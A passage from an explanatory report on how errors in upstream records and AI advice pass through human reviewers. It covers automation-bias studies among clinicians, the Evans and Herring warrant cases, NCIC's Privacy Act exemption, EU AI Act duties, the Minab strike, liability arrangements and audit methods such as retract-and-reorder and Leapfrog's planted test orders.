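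Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct answers. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

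*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a similar gap. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Some of this gap may exist because the software erred on cases that were hard for everyone. Clinicians also seemed more confident with the software on, whether or not it was right, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

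Explanations have worked poorly as a remedy so far, even though they give the reviewer something to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

Citations can even make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first on their own. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and answered again. The wrong answers were the system's own mistakes, not errors planted for the study.

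Overall, the system raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. The worrying cases are the 48 in which the doctor had been right and the system was wrong. When the doctors thought that none of the sources supported the system's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

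The doctors were comparing an answer with sources that the same system had chosen. A doctor can do this kind of match check carefully and still reach the wrong diagnosis, for example if the source is accurate but describes a condition the patient does not have. The numbers are small, however, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because a doctor who was already wavering may have been more willing to see support in a source.

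### Reviewers who resisted

Some reviewers do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI model. They adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%.

That percentage mostly reflects the quality of the model, which was wrong only 120 times. The pathologists went wrong with it in 12 of those 120 cases (10%). Chanda's doctors abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) in which the system contradicted it with a wrong one, but those 17 cases were only 2.3% of all their decisions. The 10% and the 35% are not strictly comparable, because the 120 cases include some that the pathologists would have got wrong anyway. Still, only the cases where the machine is wrong show whether a reviewer resists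 its errors, and when such cases are rare, dividing by all cases makes almost any reviewer look reliable.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had a less favourable result. Medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. Time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgment, which stayed at about 7%, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

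It is unclear why the lung pathologists did so much better than the radiologists. Both groups could examine the image themselves, so access to separate evidence does not explain the difference. Dratsch's radiologists saw far more wrong suggestions, and they rated mammograms on a scale with several categories, where a wrong rating may look nearly as plausible as the right one.

Reviewers also need knowledge that the machine lacks. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine may add little, and could make results worse by often overruling it.

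Experiments with written cases may understate what clinicians can contribute, though. The doctor reads the same text as the program and cannot examine the patient, ring a relative or look in a drug cupboard, which are the checks that would reveal an error in the text.

### When a person in the chain is a reality check

A person can test a record only with evidence that did not come from it. The Boston nurses who caught allergy errors had such evidence because they had asked the patients. Laboratory tests can also provide it. In PSNet's *Medication Overdose*, a blood test showed a patient's level of the epilepsy drug phenytoin at 98, when it should have been between 10 and 20. Staff withheld the drug until the level was back in range. The test result did not depend on how anyone had read the order. But it came after the overdose, and a check before the first dose would have been better.

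The evidence also has to influence the decision. Levitt had half a cup of tablets in front of her but set her doubt aside when the scan agreed with the order. One way to protect such a doubt is to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the system's, and have someone else settle any disagreement. In the dermatology study, either the doctor or the system, but not both, was right in 219 of 736 cases. A third opinion on 30% of cases would be expensive, but those cases include all 48 in which the doctor was right and the system was wrong. The doctors in that study gave their own answers first and still gave up 17 right ones, so that step alone was not enough.

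Reviewers need more time for harder checks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. If a proper check takes ten minutes, an organisation that makes 1,000 decisions a day needs 21 reviewers working eight hours each. A single reviewer would have 29 seconds per decision, enough to compare two fields on a screen but rarely enough to find out whether either is true. An organisation that can afford only one reviewer could instead have that person spend ten minutes on each of the 48 decisions that would do the most harm if the record were wrong.

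Refusing an order has to be a normal part of a checker's job. The pharmacists in Philadelphia rejected orders routinely, so a doctor whose order came back had no reason to be surprised. Nobody had forbidden Levitt to question the dose, but she was new to the ward and would have had to interrupt a busy colleague, while giving the tablets required no explanation. A hospital can make questioning a dose easier by letting a nurse put it on hold until a pharmacist calls back.

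When a checker rejects an entry, someone usually makes a new one, which may also be wrong. The pharmacist was right to query the first Septra order, but the overdose came from the doctor's correction. Whoever raises a doubt should therefore see the corrected order, including its unit and the number of tablets, before the pharmacy releases the drug.

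## Who answers for an error made upstream

A court deciding who is responsible for a harmful act usually starts by asking whether the person who carried it out behaved reasonably. Someone who relied on a wrong record has often behaved reasonably. The victim may then have to look for whoever made or kept the record, and may have no legal claim against them.

### Arrests on cancelled warrants

In January 1991 a Phoenix police officer stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way on a one-way street. The computer in the patrol car showed a warrant for his arrest, so the officer arrested him, searched the car and found marijuana. But a judge had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier. A court clerk should then have phoned the sheriff's office to have it deleted, and noted in the file who had spoken to whom. The file contained no such note, and the sheriff's office had no record of a call.

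In the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), Evans relied on the exclusionary rule, which lets American judges bar evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search or arrest. Seven of the nine justices declined to apply it. They reasoned that the rule exists to deter police misconduct, and that losing the evidence would not make court clerks more careful because clerks have no stake in who wins a prosecution. They also reasoned that the officer had been right to act on what the computer showed him. The justices assumed that the court had made the mistake, although the trial judge had never decided whether the court or the sheriff's office was at fault.

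The US Supreme Court's *Herring v. United States* (2009) concerned an error in the police's own files. In July 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked a clerk whether Bennie Dean Herring had an outstanding warrant. The database of neighbouring Dale County listed one. The clerk asked Dale County to fax a copy, but the investigator arrested Herring without waiting for it and found methamphetamine and a pistol. The Dale County clerk could not find the paper warrant and learned that the court had recalled it five months earlier. This took 10 to 15 minutes, so waiting for the fax would have prevented the arrest.

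The Court again admitted the evidence, by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that excluding evidence can let a guilty person go free. He thought this risk justified only if the police had acted deliberately, recklessly or with gross negligence, or in some circumstances if their negligence was recurring or systemic. He described the Dale County mistake as isolated negligence "attenuated from the arrest", meaning remote from it.

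Upstream errors are nearly always remote from the action they cause, so this reasoning helps their victims least. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Herring v. United States* (2009), suggested that the opinion's broad language might apply to far more than minor record-keeping errors.

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, called electronic databases "the nervous system of contemporary criminal justice operations". She thought the threat of losing evidence would influence the managers who run a records system, even if it did not influence the clerk who makes a slip. The Dale County sheriff's database had no electronic link to the court clerk's database, although both offices were in the same building. Staff updated the warrants by hand, and nothing in the case suggested that anyone routinely checked them. A department that lost cases over such errors would have a reason to link the two databases.

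She also doubted that someone like Herring had any other remedy. The arresting officer would have immunity, federal civil rights law does not make a police department liable for its employees' negligence, and it may be impossible to identify the employee who made the mistake.

Roberts accepted that exclusion might deter some carelessness and disputed only whether that was enough to justify losing the evidence. Ginsburg has the better argument about who could have prevented the error. But excluding evidence is a crude way to influence those people, because it helps only defendants who were carrying something illegal. If one wrongful arrest in 20 turns up drugs or a gun, the police lose evidence in that case, but exclusion does nothing for the other 19 people.

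Excluding evidence could not help people like Terry Dean Rogan, whose case Ginsburg described in her *Evans* dissent. A man suspected of robbery and murder had been using Rogan's name. In 1982 the Los Angeles police entered a warrant under that name in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI's national database, without a physical description of the suspect. Over the next two years, police in Michigan and Oklahoma arrested Rogan four times after minor traffic stops, three times at gunpoint. In 1987 a federal court held Los Angeles liable because the city had not trained its officers to handle such entries properly. A city can therefore be liable for a bad practice, but not for a single clerk's mistake.

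Proving a bad practice is difficult. A department that never checks its database has no error count for a defendant to request. In *Herring*, the evidence that errors were rare came from the memories of the investigator and two clerks, one of whom first testified that there had been problems "several times" and then corrected herself.

Justice O'Connor, who joined the majority in *Evans*, wrote that police may not rely on computer records "blindly". She thought it would be unreasonable to use a system that had no means of staying accurate over time and routinely led to false arrests. Under her test, a court would consider the database as well as the officer's conduct, but someone would still have to collect evidence about the database's accuracy and the false arrests it led to.

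### The exemption for the national crime database

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires US federal agencies to keep the records they use in decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to those people. In March 2003 the FBI exempted NCIC from this duty.

The FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2003) gives two main reasons. The first is that investigators cannot know in advance which information will prove accurate or relevant. The second is that the vast majority of the records come from other agencies, which makes it "administratively impossible" to ensure that they comply. The FBI urged those agencies to keep their records accurate.

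The first reason makes sense for a tip or a suspicion, but not for a warrant, since a court has either cancelled it or not. The second is a reason to place the duty on the agency that enters the record, because an official in Phoenix can search the files of a Phoenix court and the FBI cannot. But the Privacy Act doesn't bind state and local agencies, so the exemption meant that no one owed that duty under the act for most of these records.

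The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) campaigned against the change and gathered more than 3,000 signatures from 47 states. The ACLU's *Coalition Letter* warned that police would risk relying unreasonably on bad data, the problem O'Connor had described.

The FBI kept the exemption, and its *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2020) responds to similar criticism by listing the bureau's safeguards. Agencies must periodically review the records they entered, and the FBI retires any record that nobody validates in time. Before making an arrest, an officer must confirm the record with the agency that submitted it. The FBI audits state repositories and a sample of local agencies every three years, and can cut off access for serious violations.

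These are good rules, and the confirmation rule would have prevented Herring's arrest if it had applied to the county's database and the investigator had obeyed it. But the FBI enforces the rules itself. It has also exempted NCIC from the Privacy Act's provisions on access, correction and lawsuits, so a person arrested on a false entry cannot use that act to demand a correction or damages. The bureau has a procedure for requesting amendments, but grants them at its "sole discretion".

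### What European law requires now and later

European data protection law gives individuals a stronger position. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, organisations must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. People can have false data about them corrected. The organisation must also pass the correction on to everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A separate directive places similar duties on police.

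This comes close to a legal duty of write-back. If Mill Road were in the EU, the family at number 41 could require the electricity company to correct its database and tell the meter contractor. This right is less useful to people who don't know a record exists, and most learn of it only when it harms them. It is also unclear how the right applies to scores, because a score of 75 may correctly record what a model calculated about a man even if he belongs to no armed group.

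The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing, migration and public benefits. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to manage where their training data comes from and how people label it. The data must also be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". These rules would cover training data in which someone had labelled a rescue worker as a militant, unless the system were military.

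The duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system, are weaker. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that they control the data. It doesn't require the data to be correct. A wrong house number is still relevant to a decision about whom to visit, and "representative" has little meaning for a single address. An agency that receives its records from elsewhere can also argue that it doesn't control them. In such cases, the person named in the record would have to rely on data protection law.

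Some of the systems that cause upstream errors may fall entirely outside the act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. That definition probably excludes a simple filter like the one that listed number 41.

The main duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026.

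| Duty | Who owes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep personal data accurate and correct it | Organisations that control the data | In force |
| Article 10, training data | Developers of high-risk AI | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26, input data and human oversight | Deployers of high-risk AI | Same dates |
| Both articles, for older systems meant for public authorities | Developers and deployers | By 2 August 2030 |
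| Both articles, for AI with exclusively military uses | Nobody | Excluded |

Other high-risk systems on the market before these dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using an old scoring system indefinitely.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and did not publish the first harmonised standard, on quality management, until October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. But the delay also postpones protection for people with false records.

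Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the military exclusion covers AI used exclusively for defence or national security. A European army could use software like Lavender for targeting without having to comply with either article, and its duties would come from the law of war.

### Whether a commander may trust a database

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Lawfare, a legal website, explains that the rule binds the country as customary law. The American military's manual treats a school as civilian unless the available information, evaluated in good faith, indicates otherwise.

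Commanders cannot inspect every building and may generally rely on intelligence they can reasonably trust. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this principle to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It advised against holding the aircrew responsible, because they had been given the wrong target, and against holding senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. It recommended against an investigation. The committee did not consider the conduct of the officials further upstream who had misidentified the building.

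How much people can verify depends on the circumstances. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* points out that the strike in Minab used a guided missile, so someone had selected the target in advance. A pilot under fire may have seconds to decide, but planners who prepare coordinates before a war usually have time to look at a recent picture.

Some lawyers would extend the duty to the information system itself. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that failing to ensure that data is good and recent would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* makes a similar argument about the accuracy and reliability of AI systems that support targeting. This reading is sensible because, if consulting a database were always enough, a military could meet its duty to verify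 more easily by keeping worse records and never testing them. A commander should therefore need some reason to believe the entries are right, such as the date someone last examined the site.

A state can violate the laws of war without any individual committing a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the Minab strike a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". It explains that an individual commits a war crime only by acting deliberately or recklessly, while a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation. The United States could therefore owe the families of Minab compensation even if no officer were guilty of a war crime.

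Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) suggests a more realistic charge against individuals, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone culpably neglected a duty, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. The blog also argues that a human must remain accountable when a target is approved. For either charge, much would depend on whether commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was old, as CNN's sources say they did, because an officer who has seen a warning can't easily claim to have trusted the record in good faith.

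Iran also had a duty to take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians. Boothby (2026) notes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that an inquiry may find the Iranian authorities failed to do so, since the school stood beside a naval base. Such a finding would make Iran responsible too, but it would not excuse the attacking side, because one side's breach does not release the other from its duties to civilians.

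### Contracts that leave clinicians liable

Hospitals and their software vendors can decide by contract who bears the cost of an error. Ross Koppel, who led the Philadelphia study of order entry, and David Kreda examined such contracts in *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009). Under a hold harmless clause, the hospital agrees not to hold the vendor liable for harm connected with the software. Koppel and Kreda found that these clauses could protect a vendor even if it had known about a fault and not told its customers.

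The vendors justified this by calling doctors, nurses and pharmacists "learned intermediaries", experts who stand between the product and the patient and should notice when the software is wrong. The idea comes from drug law, where a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor has generally done its duty to the patient.

Clauses that make the clinician responsible for catching errors, whether or not they can be caught, work tolerably well if the software suggests an absurd dose. They work badly if it shows one patient's blood test under another's name, because even a careful doctor can't see the mistake. They also weaken the vendor's incentive to fix a confusing screen, since other people bear the consequences of the mistakes it causes.

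Vendors can reasonably argue that hospitals choose many of the settings and enter the data themselves. Palantir took a similar position when it disclaimed responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike. A fairer contract would divide liability according to control, with the vendor answering for a faulty calculation and the hospital for the dose limits it sets.

Some contracts also stopped hospitals from telling one another about faults. Since 2020, American rules have barred developers of certified health record systems from imposing most such restrictions. The rules make it easier to learn about a dangerous screen, but they do not change who pays for injuries it causes.

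### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may likewise take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

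One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the control room operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the panel suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether it had closed.

Her argument fits medicine well, where the doctor who signs a scribe's draft takes responsibility for sentences that software wrote. It fits the warrant cases less well, because the nearest person was the arresting officer, and the courts excused him. In *Martin v. United States*, by contrast, an appeals court in October 2026 reversed an earlier decision granting immunity to the FBI agent who had the correct address but went to the wrong house. An officer who relies on an incorrect record can therefore be better protected than one who has the correct information and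 fails to follow it.

Looking further up the chain creates a different difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. If enough people contribute to a decision, each can truthfully point to someone else. At Minab, the people involved include those who failed to update the database, the analyst whose note never reached it, the officers who prepared the coordinates, the commanders who set the pace, and the officials who cut the civilian-harm staff. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) attributes the strike to a "structural condition" in which outdated intelligence combines with systems built for speed. This explanation is convincing, but it doesn't identify anyone who could be disciplined or sued.

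Blaming the operator can hide the cause, as Elish argues, but a full account of the causes may leave nobody answerable, as her critics point out. These concerns are easier to reconcile if the organisation owes the victim a remedy first and then works out which of its staff, suppliers or rules failed. Under that arrangement, Herring's lawyers would not have needed to find out which Dale County employee forgot to update the computer.

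### Owners, strict liability and compensation without fault

One remedy is to give every record a named owner, a person or office that must keep it correct. The FBI's validation rule resembles this, because it requires the agency that entered a warrant to review the entry or lose it. An owner gives victims and frontline staff someone to contact, and makes it harder for an agency to treat a record as somebody else's responsibility. In Minab, an owner for the naval base entry would have been the obvious recipient of the 2019 note.

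The owner also needs time and the authority to make changes. A clerk who owns 5,000 warrants and spends ten minutes a year on each needs 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour days. If the agency allows only ten days for the work, it makes the clerk answerable for warrants they don't have time to check.

Strict liability makes an organisation pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless. Its main advantage is that the organisation, which knows its own systems, must then decide which checks are worth their cost. With remote switches, the electricity company wrongly disconnected 180 families a year because of bad records. Phoning every household before disconnection would have cut that to 80. If 10,000 calls cost £20,000 and each wrongly disconnected family receives £300, the calls are worth making because they save £30,000 in compensation. If families must prove carelessness and only one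 in ten can, the calls save £3,000, and the company has no financial reason to make them.

The size of the payment also matters. At £100 per family, the calls would save only £10,000 even under strict liability. The incentive is weaker still for a police force or an army, because taxpayers pay and the money may not come from the budget of the office that keeps the records.

European data protection law takes an intermediate position. A person harmed by unlawful processing can claim compensation, and the organisation avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible, so the victim doesn't have to trace the error through someone else's systems. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, won't require an injured person to prove carelessness. But it does not treat information itself as a product, so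 it probably won't help someone harmed by a false entry that the software displayed correctly.

No-fault compensation goes further by separating payment from any finding about the defendant. New Zealand's public scheme compensates people injured by medical treatment without requiring them to show that a doctor was negligent. This spares patients a lawsuit and gives staff less reason to conceal a mistake. But if the money comes from a common fund, the hospital that caused the injury may face little pressure to change.

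After the Belgrade bombing, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy. The victims received compensation without waiting for a court to decide who had misread the maps. The CIA also held some of the people upstream responsible for the error, dismissing one officer and reprimanding six others.

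Payment does not correct a database, however. The Martins could have received a cheque after every visit and still had officers at the door the following week. Any settlement for an upstream error should therefore also require the organisation to correct the entry, notify everyone who received a copy, and send the victim a letter confirming that it has done so, like the one Rose Martin asked for in 2010.

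## What to audit when final decisions no longer show the error

An organisation can't correct a false record or compensate anyone for it until someone discovers that it is false, and reviewing decisions is a poor way to find out. An auditor reviewing the electricity company's sixty disconnections would see the same closed accounts that the supervisor saw, and would mark every decision correct, including the one about number 41. Reviewing 6,000 approvals instead of sixty would miss the error in the same way, and would leave the auditor more confident that the decisions were correct.

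A review of final decisions can expose a supervisor who approves addresses with no closed account, or a program that applies the wrong rule. But the auditor is repeating the supervisor's check that each address matches a closed account. To find upstream errors, the auditor has to examine the records and how they reach the people who act on them.

### Six things to examine

| What to examine | Data the auditor needs | Method | Blind spot |
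|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A log of who entered or changed each record, when, and from what source | Trace a sample of records back to the original document or witness | The original source may be wrong |
| Age since the last reality check | The date someone last compared the record with the world, and the evidence they used | Check the oldest records again | Some records become false the day after a check |
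| Links between databases | A list of which systems exchange data, and an extract from each | Compare entries and investigate disagreements | Databases that share a mistake agree |
| Thresholds and label definitions | Every setting and definition, with the date of each change | After a change, check new cases on both sides of the threshold, with two people labelling them separately | Both people may apply the same bad definition |
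| Overridden warnings | Each warning, the response and the reason given | Investigate a sample of overrides | Many errors set off no warning |
| Time from report to correction | The time of the report and of the correction in each copy | Follow individual corrections through every system | Some errors go unreported, and some copies are unknown |

Much of the provenance data already exists for NCIC, the FBI's national crime database. According to the FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Systems of Records* (2026), the database's transaction log covers every entry, update, search and cancellation except searches for gun background checks, and the bureau now keeps the log for the life of the system. An auditor who found a false entry could use the log to identify the agencies that had looked it up and warn them. The log doesn't show what happens to an entry after an officer copies it into a local file.

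A recent validation date does not necessarily mean that a record's information is current. The U.S. Department of Justice's *NCIC Validation Procedures*, a 2019 staff guide, tells validators to look up an entry, compare it with the documents on file and type three initials into a field. The record then displays a new validation date. Validators are also supposed to consult a court, a victim or another suitable source, but the date looks the same if they skip that step. The military reviewed the Minab entry several times without correcting it. A database should therefore store the date of the last reality check separately from the date of the last review.

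An auditor can look for missing connections between databases without seeing any individual record. The Decoder reports that at least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. A list of systems and their connections would have revealed this gap before the war, but finding the 2019 note about the school would have required comparing the entries themselves.

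The auditor should test the weakest threshold setting in use. Some hospitals show fewer warnings to senior doctors than to junior ones, or the reverse, so testing one group's settings may not show much about the other's. With a scoring system like Lavender, the auditor should separately sample the cases just above the threshold, because they are much more likely to be wrong than the list as a whole.

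The time it takes to correct the last copy of an error matters more than the average. Suppose a company corrects 19 copies of an address in one day and the twentieth after three years. The average is 56 days, but the people at that address are at risk for three years. In Washington, police came back to a house about two years after its residents had told them of the mistake. According to the D.C. Police Complaints Board, an officer apparently assured at least one resident that the department would now remove the address. An auditor would check whether the department removed it.

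### Orders that doctors cancel within minutes

Order entry software records when a doctor places an order and when someone cancels it, which gives hospitals an inexpensive way to look for errors. *Identifying drug orders stopped within 45 minutes of prescribing* summarises a 2008 study by Koppel, Leonard and colleagues at an urban hospital. Over 24 days, they followed up 114 drug orders, placed by 75 doctors, that were stopped within two hours. They interviewed the doctors in real time, and a pharmacist or physician independently reviewed each order.

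Two-thirds of the orders stopped within 45 minutes were inappropriate, for example because the drug or dose was wrong, compared with 55% of all 114 orders. Doctors often caught their own mistakes, but in many cases a nurse, a pharmacist or another doctor prompted the change.

Some software also lets clinicians mark a cancelled order as an error and give a reason. In *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023) reviewed 15 American studies of automated searches and found that the reasons were much less reliable than the marks. In one study, 93% of the marked orders were real errors, but only 70% of the recorded reasons were right. In another, the reason "wrong patient" was right only 48% of the time.

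The retract-and-reorder measure, which Jason Adelman and colleagues published in 2013, is based on what the clinician does next rather than on the stated reason. It counts a probable wrong-patient error when a clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes and, within another 10, places it for a different patient. When researchers telephoned clinicians soon afterwards, 76.2% of these events proved to be wrong-patient errors.

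The calls also helped explain the errors. Interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the errors, and clicking on a neighbouring name for only 10.6%. The closely spaced patient list in Philadelphia was a hazard, but a hospital that only redesigned its list might prevent few wrong-patient orders.

In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) extend the method to other mistakes. In 2018, clinicians in their health system placed 21.4 million orders and retracted about 386,000 of them within 30 minutes. About 11,500 of these fit the wrong-patient pattern. Clinicians re-entered another 112,000 for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose.

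Such changes are not always corrections. A doctor who replaces 29 units of insulin with 30 may just be ordering what is available, while a change from 3 units to 30 probably corrects a mistake. New test results can also make a different dose appropriate. To find out how often the measure correctly identified a mistake, Spector and colleagues interviewed clinicians within six hours, and two reviewers classified each event.

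For orders with the wrong frequency, the reviewers confirmed 130 of 151 events, or 86%. The search had found 13,186 such events among 6.2 million orders, so roughly 11,000 were probably real errors. Allowing only five minutes to cancel and two to reorder raised the accuracy to 90%, but the search then found fewer than half as many events.

The method's main weakness is that it finds only errors that someone catches quickly. Suppose doctors place 100 of every 100,000 orders for the wrong patient and soon correct 80 of them. If the ward becomes busier and they correct only 60, the number of missed errors doubles from 20 to 40, but the measure falls from 80 to 60, which looks like an improvement. In the formula for harmful errors, the measure counts some of the caught errors, e·c, and none of the missed errors that harm patients, e·(1 − c).

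Spector and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses errors that reach patients. They argue that near misses have the same causes and are up to 100 times as common, which gives researchers enough cases for an experiment. This makes the measure more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for deciding whether either is safe. But the comparison is fair only if clinicians notice their mistakes equally fast with both versions.

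### Testing the limit on open charts

In 2016, US government guidance recommended that hospitals limit clinicians to displaying one patient's record at a time. Doctors had reported switching to another patient's record during an interruption and then placing an order without switching back. The recommendation was based on expert opinion and interviews.

A randomised trial published in 2019 used the retract-and-reorder measure to compare a limit of one open record with a limit of four. The trial covered 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders. Becker's Hospital Review reports 90.7 wrong-patient order sessions per 100,000 with the stricter limit and 88 with the looser one, so the restriction showed no benefit. But clinicians who could open four records placed most of their orders with only one open, which made the trial a weaker test than its size suggests.

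The government has since dropped the recommendation. In *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain that several less rigorous studies had also found no benefit, and that the limit seemed to create new hazards. Some clinicians got around it by using a colleague's login or giving orders aloud. An audit that checked only whether hospitals followed the guidance would have rated them well for following a rule that did not appear to work.

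The revised guidance puts more weight on showing the patient's photograph. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that a photograph was associated with 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event at a children's hospital system. This is promising, but patients with and without photographs may differ in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

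### The Leapfrog test and its planted errors

An auditor who plants an error already knows it is false and only has to see whether anyone catches it. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit founded by large employers and other purchasers of health care, has used this method to test American hospitals' order entry systems since 2009.

The hospital downloads a set of invented patients and enters their ages, diagnoses and test results into its live system or an exact copy. A clinician who normally prescribes there then places the test orders. Many of these orders would be dangerous for a real patient, and almost all of the original scenarios came from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The clinician records any warning and cancels the order. The hospital's score is the percentage of dangerous orders that set off a suitable warning.

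Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed safety scores from 2,314 hospitals. The average rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Basic checks did much better than checks that combined information from different parts of the chart. In 2018, hospitals' systems caught 98.4% of orders that conflicted with an allergy, but only 33.2% of orders made dangerous by the patient's diagnosis.

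Under the current standard, described in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer, and its system must warn about at least 60% of the serious test errors. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met the standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. This is progress, but a hospital can pass even if its software misses four in ten of the serious test errors. Participation is voluntary, so the hospitals that take part may be better than average.

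The test reveals problems that inspecting the product would miss. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used drug database scored 94% with all its alerts switched on. Hospitals using the same product averaged between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019, and in 2018 their scores ranged from 24% to 100%. The choice of health record software explained almost none of the variation, which suggests the hospitals' own settings mattered most.

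Two of the paper's five authors work for the database's manufacturer, which has an interest in that conclusion. But among the test orders that could have killed a patient, the hospitals' systems missed almost one in five in 2018, while the product with its factory settings missed none. Someone at each hospital should be able to explain why those alerts were off. Hospitals should not simply copy the factory settings, however, because switching on every alert would overwhelm doctors with warnings.

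The Leapfrog test measures whether a warning appears, but a doctor may still dismiss it. The software at UCSF warned both the doctor and the pharmacist about Pablo Garcia's overdose, so it would have received full credit for that order. The test also would not show how often staff make charting errors, such as recording a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, because the hospital enters the invented patients' details exactly as given.

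Even so, higher scores seem to go with safer care. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each five-point increase was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. Hospitals with good settings may also be more careful in other ways, so the alerts may not account for all of the difference.

Other organisations could measure their interception rate by planting errors. The electricity company could add 20 occupied flats belonging to its own staff to the closed accounts, block the switches at those flats, and count how many of the entries someone questions. If staff catch 12, the estimated rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. A military could test Maven's new function, which is supposed to flag inconsistent intelligence, by adding entries with labels the military knows are false.

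Test data planted for an audit has to be removed afterwards. The police visits to the Martins in Brooklyn began with test data that nobody removed. The Leapfrog procedure requires the prescriber to cancel each test order before entering the next one. Hospitals that run the test on their live system also have to tell other departments not to fill the orders or bill the invented patients. An obviously fake name, such as "Test Patient 7", helps staff recognize any copy that remains.

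### Rechecking warrants on a schedule

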